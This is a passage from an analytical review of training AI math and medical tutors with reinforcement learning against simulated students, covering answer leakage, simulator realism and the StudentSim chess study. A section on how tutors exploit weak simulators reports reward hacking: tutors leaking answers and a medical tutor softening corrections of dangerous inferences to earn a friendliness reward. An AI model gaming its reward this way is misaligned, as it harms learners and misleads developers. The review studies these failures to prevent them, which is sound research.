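| Leakage, untrained | 29.3% | 93% |
| Leakage, TutorRL | 5.3–25.1%, depending on the penalty | 83% |

The problems are an unlikely cause, because both papers take them from BigMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and Macina and colleagues cite the earlier paper for their selection of problems. The six missing test problems are the ones for which they couldn't produce a valid variant. The simulated student is also the same model, but it always speaks first in the newer tests, while the tutor opened half of the earlier dialogues.

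The new instructions forbid more, so if anything they should have reduced leakage. But they are also longer and more complicated than the ones TutorRL trained with, so a 7-billion-parameter model may have had trouble following them. Longer dialogues give the tutor more chances to leak the answer, but five extra turns are unlikely to account for a rise from 29% to 93%.

The remaining explanations are the judge and the definition, and I suspect the definition matters more. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a dialogue as an example with no leaked solution. The student has to minimize an expression involving x and y, given that two vectors are perpendicular. The tutor's opening message suggests using this fact to relate x and y, and adds that the dot product of perpendicular vectors is zero. This is a good hint under the older definition, but the dialogue fails under the rule in Macina and colleagues'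 training gate because the tutor names the key formula before the student has tried anything. If Gemini applied the same rule in the tests, a tutor that habitually opens like this would be marked as leaking nearly every time.

TutorRL may then have learned to avoid only what its training judge penalized. It stopped writing out whole solutions but kept naming methods, which the old definition allowed. Its leakage under the new definition was only a little lower than the untrained model's (83% versus 93%, with non-overlapping confidence intervals). Having both judges rate the same dialogues under both definitions would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the judges and how much from the definitions.

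Other researchers define a leak differently. The judge in *SafeTutors* (2026) counts the final answer or any key intermediate step from the reference solution as a leak. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) count only the final answer. On GSM8K problems, they measured leakage rates from 17% to 83% for the same model, TutorRL-7B, depending on how the simulated student behaved.

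The stricter definition may not be better. A student who has never seen the dot product can't be expected to think of it, and a tutor that is not allowed to mention it until the student has tried something could waste several turns. Macina and colleagues allow for this by letting the tutor demonstrate the idea on a different example when a student is truly stuck.

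## Whether simulated students respond to teaching as people do

An outcome reward depends both on the design of the test of learning and on how well the language model taking it stands in for a student. A simulated student can resemble a real one in how it talks, what errors it makes, or how it changes after instruction.

Suppose a child works out 325 − 74 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gets 351. A simulator that writes "i got 351" sounds like the child. If it also answers 315 for 325 − 30, it makes the child's errors. It is harder to make the simulator learn as the child does. If the child would drop the method only after learning how to exchange a hundred for ten tens, the simulator shouldn't find the right answer as soon as a tutor says that 351 is wrong.

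Outcome rewards depend most on how the simulated student changes, because they compare its results after different lessons. In GRPO training, every dialogue in a group has the same student and problem. A student that is slightly too able or too formal is therefore the same in every dialogue, and the flaw won't necessarily change which one gets the highest reward. But if the student improves as much after a bad explanation as after a good one, training can't favour the good one.

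### Predicting a real student's next message

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues tested how closely simulators' messages matched those of real students. They used chats from Eedi, an online learning platform, in which trained human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics problems. Each simulator read a real dialogue up to one of the tutor's messages and wrote the student's next message. The researchers scored its match to the student's actual message on seven measures, using 382 test dialogues.

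They gave GPT-4.1 instructions adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. In another version, which they treated as an upper limit for prompting, GPT-4.1 also saw a summary of how the student behaved in that same dialogue. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate real students' messages, then used DPO to favor messages with a higher average on the seven measures.

| Match with the real student's message | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-4.1, with summary | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
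|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of move (dialogue act) | 50.0% | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| Both right or both wrong | 59.3% | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| Same error, if the student was wrong | 2.2% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| Change in estimated knowledge (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Meaning (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Wording (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Fit with the tutor's real reply (0–1) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning made the simulator sound more like a student. Real students averaged 4.1 words per message, the fine-tuned model 2.3, and GPT-4.1 10.9, even with an example dialogue in its prompt. When one tutor offered to leave a student to enter the answer, the student wrote "yes", while a prompted reasoning model wrote, "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Most of the improvement came from imitating real messages, since the model already matched 66.7% of dialogue acts before DPO.

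Fine-tuning improved the simulation of students' errors much less. The best result without a summary was 8.2%, from a smaller Llama model. GPT-4.1 matched whether the student was right or wrong slightly more often than the fine-tuned model did, but mainly because it usually gave correct answers and real students were right more often than not. Training a tutor on such a simulated student will expose it to too few mistakes.

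A simulator can make realistic errors and still score low on matching them, because it may make a mistake that is common among students but that this student didn't make. The same student might also have answered differently on another day, so nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. For training a tutor, a realistic mix of errors across many students might be enough, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

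The measure closest to learning uses a knowledge-tracing model to estimate how much each message raises or lowers the student's mastery of the relevant skills. The researchers sort these changes into five bands of equal size and score how close the simulated message's band is to the real one's. The scores are 0.81 and 0.88, but a simulator whose changes always fell in the middle band would score 0.70. The model also estimates both changes from the same real conversation, with only the last message differing. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a simulated student would learn from a whole lesson as a real one does.

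Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring mathematics checked 190 student turns. Their results followed a similar pattern:

| Evaluators' judgement | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-4.1, with summary | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of move | 61% | 65% | 79% |
| Both right or both wrong | 61% | 71% | 64% |
| Same error | 4% | 24% | 6% |

The evaluators' figures are mostly higher than the automatic ones, probably because the evaluators judged only later messages, which are easier to predict. The error percentages are consistent with 2, 12 and 3 matches out of 49, so the gap between 4% and 6% may be a single answer. The evaluators agreed well with the automatic measures of moves, correctness and errors. They did not rate changes in knowledge, the measure closest to learning, because the researchers considered this too subjective.

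### What teachers notice

Teachers who have held whole conversations with a simulated student can judge its realism more broadly than a comparison of single messages allows. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers and tutors who had held an average of 35 conversations each with GPT-3.5 for the MathDial dataset. The model played a sixth-grader who believed a wrong solution was correct.

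The teachers found the simulated students' emotions least realistic. Eight noticed little emotion, and half described the messages as generally positive. They said their own students often felt frustrated, afraid or embarrassed when confused. Eight also said that some real students give up or go quiet, which the simulated ones never did. Ten found the simulated students attentive, but one pointed out that they asked no questions to help their understanding.

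Martynova and colleagues also compared MathDial with records of human teaching. The simulated students produced 68% of the words in their conversations, while human students produced 12% to 34%. Some of the human records were classroom transcripts, where a teacher naturally talks more, but others were one-to-one text chats.

The teachers observed that the simulated students' knowledge sometimes made huge jumps instead of building up gradually. They also found that the simulated students sometimes agreed too readily and changed their whole approach, whereas some of their real students react with denial. At other times, the simulated students repeated the same wrong solution, and a quarter of the teachers had to tell them part of the answer. Most teachers considered this stubbornness normal.

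In the larger dataset, teachers rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because a teacher can find a response believable without knowing whether a real student would have given it after the same explanation. The student's confusion was resolved in 83% of the conversations rated typical but only 43% of the others, so teachers may have been more willing to call a conversation typical if it went well. Teachers also supplied human explanations for odd behaviour. One attributed a misreading to the kind of difficulty that students with dyslexia have, and another wasn't troubled by contradictions because real students "always contradict themselves".

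A simulated student's behavior also depends on who is teaching it. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 49 online lessons between university volunteers and Chinese fifth-graders with simulated lessons on the same problems, in which GPT-4o played both roles. The simulated students more often gave minimal replies, such as "okay", or refused to answer, while the children gave more factual answers. This is almost the opposite of the talkative student in MathDial. However, the GPT-4o tutor asked fewer questions and explained more than the volunteers, so its student had fewer chances to give a factual answer. A simulator that seems realistic with a human teacher may therefore behave differently with the tutoring model it is meant to train.

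### Correcting a mistake for the right reason

The teachers' complaint about over-ready agreement can be tested by changing what the tutor says and keeping everything else the same. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, give a language model a problem and a wrong answer and tell it to play the student who gave that answer. For example, the student might add the numerators and denominators of 1/2 + 1/4 and get 2/6. The model then receives one of three kinds of feedback:

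- Targeted feedback addresses the actual misconception, for example by explaining that the fractions need a common denominator.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, for example one about multiplication.
- Generic feedback only tells the student that the answer is wrong.

Do and colleagues record how often the model switches to the correct answer after each kind and combine the three rates into the Selective Flip Score:

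Selective Flip Score = F_targeted − (F_misaligned + F_generic) / 2

A student would score 1 if they always corrected the answer after targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 if they corrected it equally often whatever the tutor said.

On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected itself in 73% of cases after targeted feedback, 68% after misaligned feedback and 59% after generic feedback. Its score is 0.73 − (0.68 + 0.59) / 2, or about +0.09. Feedback on the right misconception beat feedback on the wrong one by only 5 percentage points. The rest of the score arises because specific feedback, even on the wrong misconception, worked better than generic feedback.

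Llama was one of the more selective models. The other six, with up to 120 billion parameters, scored between +0.01 and +0.10 on these problems. GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases. Prompting the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

This matters for outcome rewards because Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues also use Llama-3.1-8B as the student in training. If the student behaved the same way there, a tutor that correctly diagnosed a misconception would gain only about 5 percentage points over one that guessed wrong. That difference is smaller than the standard error of a success rate measured over 16 attempts, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single dialogue, though it could still add up over many.

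Do and colleagues argue that the models treat any correction as a cue to solve the problem again with their own knowledge. In one example, a Qwen model received feedback on the wrong misconception but corrected itself by reasoning that absolute values can't be negative, an idea that appeared only in the targeted feedback, which it hadn't received. Across the seven models, those that most often corrected themselves after generic feedback also had the lowest scores, as this explanation predicts.

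One objection is that the test is unfair, because the researchers gave the model only the wrong answer and not the misconception it was supposed to have, and several misconceptions can lead to the same answer. Do and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the model first explains how it reached the wrong answer. The stronger models often gave a coherent explanation that fitted the intended misconception, but abandoned it just as readily after feedback.

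A more serious limitation is that no real students took the test, so we don't know what score a realistic simulator should get. Children sometimes find a careless mistake as soon as they hear that an answer is wrong, and they often keep a misconception even after a good explanation. A simulator that scored 1 would be easier to teach than most people, though real students would probably score well above zero.

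### Training a student to be selective

Simulated students can be trained to respond selectively to feedback. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ideal student responses to each kind of feedback. After targeted feedback, the ideal student corrects the answer and engages with the explanation. After the other two kinds, it keeps its answer, argues for it or expresses confusion. A judge removed responses that didn't fit, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on the rest.

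| Model | Gain on arithmetic problems | Gain on Eedi problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

The gains were smaller on Eedi, perhaps because its misconceptions are more closely related, which makes it harder to tell relevant feedback from irrelevant feedback. The training also carried over from one set of problems to the other, so the models didn't just memorize responses to particular questions.

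The researchers then applied GRPO with a reward based on the same idea. After targeted feedback, the student earns +1 for correcting the answer and −1 for failing to. After misaligned or generic feedback, it earns −0.5 for correcting the answer and +0.5 for keeping it. If the three kinds are equally common, the expected reward is:

[(2F_targeted − 1) + (0.5 − F_misaligned) + (0.5 − F_generic)] / 3 = ⅔ × Selective Flip Score

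Training on this reward therefore raises the score directly. It produced more consistent improvements over the fine-tuned models than DPO did. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the student corrected itself more often after targeted feedback but no more often after misaligned feedback. Both rates rose with Llama on the Eedi problems.

But all of this training is based on a definition of a good simulated student rather than on records of real students. One language model wrote the feedback, another wrote the ideal responses, and the definition requires the student to learn whenever the feedback is well targeted. The results show that developers can stop a model from correcting itself indiscriminately, but they don't show that the trained model changes its mind when a child would.

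### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues call the underlying problem the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026). Developers train language models to know a great deal and to correct their own mistakes, then ask them to behave like someone who knows little. A model playing a child who has never learned to exchange tens can't unlearn the method on request, so it may draw on knowledge that a real child wouldn't have when it writes the child's answers.

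Yuan and colleagues propose that developers define an "epistemic boundary" for each simulated student, specifying which concepts, strategies and resources the student can use at a given moment and which gaps or misconceptions cause its errors. The student should make the same error on every problem where the misconception applies, continue to make it throughout a conversation, and perform normally on everything else. For example, a simulated child who fails at exchanging tens should still be able to add 3 and 4.

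They also distinguish simulating performance from simulating learning. A student that only needs to reproduce typical answers, for example to estimate how hard an exam question is, can stay the same throughout. One that trains a tutor needs rules for how its knowledge changes. Yuan and colleagues suggest labelling every simulator by how much its designer has specified:

| Level | What determines the student's knowledge and errors |
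|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing specified |
| E1 | A fixed set of knowledge, skills or errors |
| E2 | An outside signal, such as the student's place in the curriculum |
| E3 | Explicit, stable misconceptions or incomplete procedures |
| E4 | A model of knowledge and learning fitted to records of real learners |

Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment. Its levels describe how a simulator should work, but a detailed specification doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

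*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) shows how often simulators given detailed profiles contradict those profiles. Its simulated children were built to help teachers practise. One of them, a third-grader called Raphael, has the subtraction misconception described at the start of this section. It should have led him to answer 315 when asked to take 30 from 325, but in one conversation he gave the correct answer, 295.

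Xu and colleagues call this competence leakage. They examined 130 conversations with three simulated children, containing 3,339 messages by the children and 488 violations of their profiles. The child showed knowledge or methods it shouldn't have had in 66.9% of violations in the subtraction scenario, 55.4% in a fifth-grade science task and 36.5% in a first-grade addition task. In 7.7% to 12.4% of violations, the child showed awareness it shouldn't have had, such as recognizing its own misconception. These figures don't measure how common violations are in general, because the researchers chose only conversations that contained at least one.

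They then tested whether earlier leaks would recur. When GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind two of the simulations, received only the teacher's question, it broke the subtraction profile again in 61.7% of attempts. Replaying the original conversation first raised the rate to 88.3%. On the science task, replaying it raised the rate from 21.6% to 37.3%. Testing a simulator with isolated questions can therefore make it look more stable than it is.

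Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose to replay conversations that had already led to a leak. When the model generated its side of the conversation afresh, the rates were 70.0% for subtraction and 33.3% for science. These are still higher than the rates for isolated questions, but the gap is much smaller for subtraction.

More capable models generally leaked less, which seems to contradict Do and colleagues' finding that stronger models were less selective. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave their models a full profile listing the misconceptions to maintain, which a more capable model may follow better. Do and colleagues gave theirs only a wrong answer, so a capable model could still work out the right one. Reasoning did not consistently reduce leakage in GPT-5.5, which leaked slightly less with high reasoning effort than without reasoning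 on isolated questions but slightly more in conversations.

A simulator that never leaked could still be unsuitable for an outcome reward. Raphael's profile instructs him not to learn the correct procedure if the teacher explains it, and to go back to his own method on the next problem. That is useful for a teacher practising drawing out a child's thinking, but a tutor could never get a reward for teaching him. An outcome reward needs a simulated student that learns from good help but doesn't correct itself without it, which is much harder to specify in a prompt.

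### Students that make their own mistakes

Macina and colleagues avoid role-play by giving their Llama student no persona or assigned misconception. They argue that its errors are therefore real failures rather than performed confusion. To raise the student's success rate during training, a tutor has to diagnose what this particular student gets wrong and correct it.

Using a student model that can't solve the problem is a good answer to the competence paradox, because the model has no hidden solution to fall back on when told its answer is wrong. Do and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, since the models that recovered least often after generic feedback were the most sensitive to the feedback's content. But Do and colleagues assigned Llama wrong answers to problems that it could often solve, so their figures for it don't directly apply to Macina and colleagues' student.

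But the answer is incomplete, because most problems that Llama often gets wrong are ones it sometimes gets right. A child with a firm misconception would fail nearly every time, and in much the same way. When Llama's answers vary between attempts, a tutor may raise its success rate by getting it to write out more steps, without correcting any misunderstanding. The simulated student improved even with a mostly silent tutor, which suggests that this happens.

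The errors also come from Llama, and nobody has shown that they resemble those of a particular group of learners. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* that weaker models sometimes match the average student, but only incidentally. Strong models outperformed the average student in every grade, and telling models to answer at a particular grade level didn't fix this. No combination of model and prompt worked across the subjects and grades they tested. A model that matches a ten-year-old's score can still get different questions wrong, and for different reasons.

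Macina and colleagues accept that a tutor's success with Llama doesn't show that it would succeed with people. They also warn that a tutor trained with one frozen student model may adapt to that model's particular failures, and suggest training with a more varied group. A varied group would reduce this risk, but the language models in it could still share errors that children don't make.

A frozen model differs most from a person in that its "learning" exists only in the transcript. This makes the masked post-test more like an exam taken with the student's own notes than a test of memory. A child might forget half of the material by the next morning, but the frozen model would have the same expected score if it were given the same transcript a month later.

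Training with a frozen student therefore can't reward a tutor for helping someone remember, for example by reviewing an idea after a delay.

### Changing the model or learning from real records

Changing a simulated student's parameters is one way to give it something closer to memory. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) suppress part of what a model knows about Python programming and then teach it again in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*. They start with Mistral-7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 concepts. To make the model "forget" a question, they train it to favour plausible wrong answers over the correct one, while preserving its performance on other questions.

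The original model answered around 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to around 75% after the mildest unlearning and below 50% after the strongest. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then coached the student by correcting its answers and explaining the concepts. After each unsuccessful attempt, the program fine-tuned the student on the dialogue and feedback, so what it learned stayed in its parameters after the conversation ended. The student recovered part of its lost accuracy, more slowly when it had forgotten more.

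This reduces the competence paradox and makes learning more lasting, but the student still doesn't learn as people do. Unlearning may hide knowledge rather than remove it, in which case relearning partly uncovers what the model already knew. The student also retries the question that the coach has just explained, so a coach could succeed by giving the answer. Song and colleagues didn't compare the student's errors or progress with those of human beginners. Fine-tuning a student inside every dialogue would also make tutor training much slower, since GRPO needs many dialogues for each problem.

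Another approach is to learn the pace of change from records of real students. Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026), in *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, trained Qwen models on 1,762 histories, averaging about 22 submissions each, from 448 students working on Python assignments at the United States Air Force Academy. They turned each history into a conversation in which the student submits a program, the automatic grader returns the test results, and the student submits a revision.

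Simulated student programmers tend to reach a fully correct solution too early. To counter this, Koutcheme and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer the student's actual next submission to a later one with a different grade. For example, if a student's program went from passing one test out of eight to passing two, the model should produce that small improvement rather than the finished program. Models that also saw the grader's feedback imitated students' debugging better than models trained on the code alone or large models that were only prompted.

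This approach comes closest of those here to comparing simulated students' changes with those of real learners, but its records cover a narrow kind of change. The researchers left out programs that didn't compile and students who never passed a test, and 97% of the remaining training histories ended in full marks. The grader also doesn't teach, so the records can show how students revise a program after learning that it failed seven tests, but not how they would respond to a tutor's question about why it failed.

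## How tutors exploit weak simulators and whether better ones prevent it

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a tutor can learn to exploit a simulated student's weaknesses. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained with one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only with that simulator. They list five hazards, each of which makes the tutor look better than it is: pretended confusion, knowledge the student shouldn't have, leaks from the student's profile, a simulator and a judge that confirm each other's mistakes, and unrealistic learning.

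Some of the resulting shortcuts have appeared in training. Others are inferences from the way simulated students behave.

### Answers placed in the dialogue

A simulated student can copy anything in the dialogue, so a tutor rewarded when the student's final answer is correct can simply include that answer, either whole or in pieces the student only has to combine. A developer would notice that a judge not used in training finds a high rate of leaked answers, and that the student's learning gain shrinks on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

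Researchers have observed this shortcut several times. TutorRL gave away the solution in nine out of ten dialogues when λ was 0, and some of Macina and colleagues' early tutors had the student repeat the answer. In exploratory runs, the medical tutor in *ClinTutor-R1* revealed the diagnosis too soon when the reward emphasized whether the group reached it. This raised the task-success score but gave the students less opportunity to inspect the evidence and reason through it themselves.

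A second failure in the exploratory work came from a different reward term, which favored friendliness or a pleasant tone. The tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or avoided a correction when a student made a dangerous medical inference. Because this process reward scored how the tutor talked rather than what the student could do afterwards, a better simulated student wouldn't necessarily have prevented the failure. The paper doesn't report how often either failure occurred.

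The developers used the rubric to counter the first failure, since a tutor that just announces the diagnosis gets a low score for teaching. They added the safety veto to counter the second. They then tested the finished tutor on 300 cases with groups of four simulated students, instructing one student in each group to state a false fact, settle on a diagnosis despite contrary evidence, or propose something unsafe. That student admitted the error and corrected it in the next turn in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% when GPT-4o was the tutor.

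This test also depends on the simulated student. A compliant student will abandon an error after almost any objection, and the developers didn't include a tutor that objected to the wrong thing. The difference between the two tutors is therefore more informative than the 88.5%.

### Vague or wrong corrections

Low Selective Flip Scores suggest that simulated students often recover from a mistake by solving the problem again, regardless of what the tutor told them. A tutor can then earn nearly the full reward by saying "that's not right, try again", or by confidently explaining a misconception the student doesn't have.

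A penalty for long messages could make the reward for a bare correction higher than the reward for a targeted explanation. At the rates Do and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the explanation would receive 0.73 and the bare correction 0.59. A length penalty that cut the explanation's reward by a fifth would lower it to 0.58, just below that of the bare correction.

This shortcut is inferred from how simulated students respond to feedback. Macina and colleagues' experiment without gates provides some related evidence because the tutor became much less accurate while the student's gain hardly changed. But that tutor also gave away more solutions, which could have kept the gain up.

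A developer could test for the shortcut by replacing the tutor's corrections with ones from other dialogues. If the student does almost as well, the content of the corrections contributes little to its performance. Human experts could also check whether the tutor's diagnoses match the students' errors, which an ordinary test of learning doesn't measure.

### Lessons fitted to one model's errors

A tutor can also become good at repairing the errors of one particular language model. Suppose a simulated student understands fractions but often makes arithmetic mistakes when it skips steps. The tutor could raise the student's success rate by asking it to write out every step of every problem. This would do little for a child who already writes out every step but believes that denominators should be added.

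This shortcut is hard to spot by reading dialogues because the advice isn't bad, and the tutor might look patient and methodical. But the learning gains it produces would fall with a simulated student built on a different model, and the tutor would tend to use the same technique regardless of the student's mistake.

This is also an inference, based on the differences between language models' errors and children's. The risk is greatest when every training dialogue uses the same frozen model, as in TutorRL and EDUARDO. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce a similar risk in their chess experiment by basing the tutor's reward on a simulator trained on many players, so that the tutor wouldn't adapt to one player's peculiarities.

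### A judge and a student with the same biases

Developers often use a judge model to catch problems that the simulated student misses, but the judge helps less if both models make the same mistakes. For example, a tutor might give a fluent but muddled explanation that the student accepts and the judge rates as clear. The tutor would then receive a high reward, and the developer would see no sign of the problem in either model's output.

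In Chang and colleagues' PEARL, the tutor and simulated student start from the same Qwen3 model, and the judge starts from a related one. Gemini models supplied the judge's training ratings and later rated both the tutor's teaching and the realism of the simulated students. The judge has a reference solution, which should help it catch many mathematical errors but helps less in deciding whether an explanation suits a particular student.

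These links make shared bias possible, but they don't show that PEARL's tutor exploited it. Teachers' preference for the trained tutor over the original model is evidence that at least part of the improvement was real. A developer can check for such exploitation by comparing the automatic scores with scores from people or from judges in unrelated model families. Agreement between several language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may have learned the same biases from similar training data.

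### StudentSim

In StudentSim, published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues try to build a simulated student that offers fewer such shortcuts. They require a simulator to make a particular person's mistakes, which they call behavioural fidelity, and to change its answers in line with guidance, which they call guidance responsiveness.

One student rarely leaves enough records to train a language model. In the collection of English essays, the median learner had written three. Training each simulator therefore takes two stages. In the first, Qwen3-4B learns common mistakes and how to revise an answer after guidance from the pooled records of many students. In the second, a copy of that model learns from one student's records.

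| Subject | Students in first stage | Records in first stage | Individual simulators | Records for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 100,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| English writing | 200 | 7,800 | 15 | 73 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 23,400 | 15 | 153 |

About four fifths of the records consist of a problem and the student's real response. The rest continue with a tutor's message and a corrected response.

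Pooling different players' records helps even when the amount of training stays the same. For three chess players, Yang and colleagues replaced the 100 players' records in the first stage with 100 copies of one player's records. Fidelity fell from 0.513 to 0.460 and responsiveness from 0.900 to 0.828.

They tested all 60 individual simulators on later records from the same students. In chess and multiple-choice mathematics, fidelity is the share of the simulator's moves or answers that match the student's. In English, it is how closely the simulator's rate and types of errors match the student's. Responsiveness is the share of cases in which the simulator responds correctly after guidance.

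| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

GPT-5.4 is a weak comparison for the chess fidelity result, which looks the most impressive, because only StudentSim's prompt included five likely moves from Maia2, a model trained to predict human chess moves. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, and StudentSim still improved on that substantially. In one position, StudentSim correctly predicted three different moves by three players, while Maia2 predicted the same move for all three.

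The mathematics result is less convincing. The students answered 70.6% of the test problems correctly, so a program that always chose the correct answer would have a fidelity of 0.706, higher than StudentSim's 0.638. The score therefore doesn't show that StudentSim reproduces students' errors. A separate score for the 29.4% of problems that students got wrong would be more useful.

### What responsiveness measures

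StudentSim's responses to guidance are only partly learned from real students' records, although Yang and colleagues describe it as learning from such records. The chess and mathematics records contain no tutoring. A language model wrote the tutor's messages, and the corrected response is the chess engine's best move or the correct answer. For English, the corrections come from real teachers, but a template supplies the rest of the tutor's message. None of the records show what the student did after the guidance.

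The simulator therefore learns from examples in which guidance always works. A real player might misunderstand the advice, try a different bad move or insist that the first one was fine. StudentSim would lose points for reproducing any of these reactions. A simulator that always gave in to the tutor and found the correct answer would get a perfect responsiveness score.

When Yang and colleagues trained a chess simulator without any guidance records, it chose the best move after guidance in only 16.7% of cases. When guidance records made up just 2.5% of the training data, it did so in 82.6% of cases. Fidelity, which measures how closely the simulator matches real players, hardly changed, so it can't be used to detect an unrealistic reaction to teaching.

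Yang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that what matters for training is whether guidance moves the student towards the right answer, and that matching each student's actual next response would mix this up with the habits that fidelity already measures. Collecting real responses to every kind of guidance would also be expensive. They accept that studies with real students are needed to show how closely responsiveness tracks what a particular student does.

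Their argument justifies a simulated student that can learn, but not one that learns from whatever a tutor says, because an outcome reward has to separate good guidance from bad. Yang and colleagues don't report how StudentSim reacts to irrelevant or mistaken advice, so it has no equivalent of a Selective Flip Score.

The results for different kinds of chess guidance do show that the message matters:

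| Guidance | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the error and states the correction | 0.965 | 0.996 |
| Compares the move with alternatives | 0.770 | 0.958 |
| Explains the plan that the position calls for | 0.622 | 0.908 |
| Asks Socratic questions | 0.517 | 0.765 |

StudentSim's success in finding the best move depended on the tutor's message, and it did best when the tutor named the move. Messages in the middle two categories can name it too. In one published example, a player needed to move the king to f7, and three of the four messages mentioned that move. The Socratic message asked how the king could help stop White's pawn and left the player to find the move.

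The Socratic result is the most promising because StudentSim found the right move from questions much more often than GPT-5.4 did. But the table also shows that the first shortcut still works, since a tutor rewarded only for StudentSim's next move would score higher by naming the move than by asking about it. StudentSim is realistic in this respect, because a real player can also play a move after hearing its name. A more realistic simulator therefore can't prevent answer leakage when the leaked answer would help a real student on the same test.

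### The chess tutor study

Yang and colleagues then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. All versions of the tutor started from the same Qwen3-VL-8B model, which had already learned to imitate examples of chess guidance. One version had no further training. Two others went through 20 steps of GRPO, one with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student and the other with StudentSim. The StudentSim version used the pooled simulator from the first stage, so the study doesn't test the simulators of individual players.

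Both rewards start from the engine's rating of how much the simulated student's new move improves on the player's mistake:

move score = tanh(improvement / 500)

The improvement is measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and is limited to between −1,500 and 1,500. The tanh function flattens large values, so an improvement of 200 scores 0.38, 500 scores 0.76 and 1,500 scores 0.995. An illegal or missing move scores −1.

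Eight competitive players rated the tutors without knowing which was which, giving 74 sets of ratings across 30 positions. Accuracy is the share of responses without an actively misleading factual error. The players scored guidance and personalization from 1 to 5, judging personalization for a student who prefers Socratic teaching.

| Tutor | Accuracy | Guidance | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
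| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

At first sight, a better simulated student made the tutor far more accurate, while a worse one made it slightly less accurate. But the StudentSim reward contained two further terms that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked:

reward = move score × style gate × perception gate

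The style gate estimates whether the tutor's message is Socratic. Its value ranges from about 0.14 for a message that certainly isn't to 1 for one that certainly is. The perception gate estimates whether the message describes the board wrongly, for example by naming a piece that isn't there, and it can cut the reward to as little as 5% of its original value.

These two terms correspond closely to two of the three human ratings. A tutor penalized for misdescribing the board should make fewer factual errors, and a tutor rewarded for a Socratic style should suit a student who prefers that style. The study includes no tutor trained with StudentSim but without the gates, and none trained with GPT-5.4 and the gates. It therefore can't show how much, if any, of the improvement in accuracy from 71.6% to 90.5% came from the better simulated student.

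Yang and colleagues argue that the gates are a benefit of StudentSim, because both are small classifiers that read its internal activity, and outside developers can't access GPT-5.4's. This is a fair practical point, but the missing comparison was still possible. The gates assess only the tutor's message, so the program could have run StudentSim alongside GPT-5.4 and multiplied GPT-5.4's move score by the two gate values.

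The style gate may also have kept the tutor from learning to name the best move. Suppose the best move is worth 0.76 and any other move earns nothing. At the response rates of the individual simulators, naming the move would earn about 0.76 on average, and asking Socratic questions would earn about 0.58. If the classifier is certain of the style in both cases, the gate reduces the reward for naming the move to 0.10 and leaves the reward for Socratic questions at 0.58. The raters didn't count how often each tutor named the best move, so the study doesn't show whether the gate prevented it.

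Multiplying by the gates shrinks the penalty when the student's move gets worse. A perception gate of 0.2 turns a move score of −0.8 into −0.16, so the tutor loses less for bad advice when it also describes the board wrongly. Applying the gates only to positive scores would avoid this.

The guidance rating is a better test of the simulator because neither gate measures guidance directly. The tutor trained with StudentSim scored 3.31 and the one trained with GPT-5.4 scored 3.08. This difference is modest, and the raters' view of factual errors could easily have influenced it. Among the three raters with chess ratings of 2000 or more, the scores were 3.17 and 2.97.

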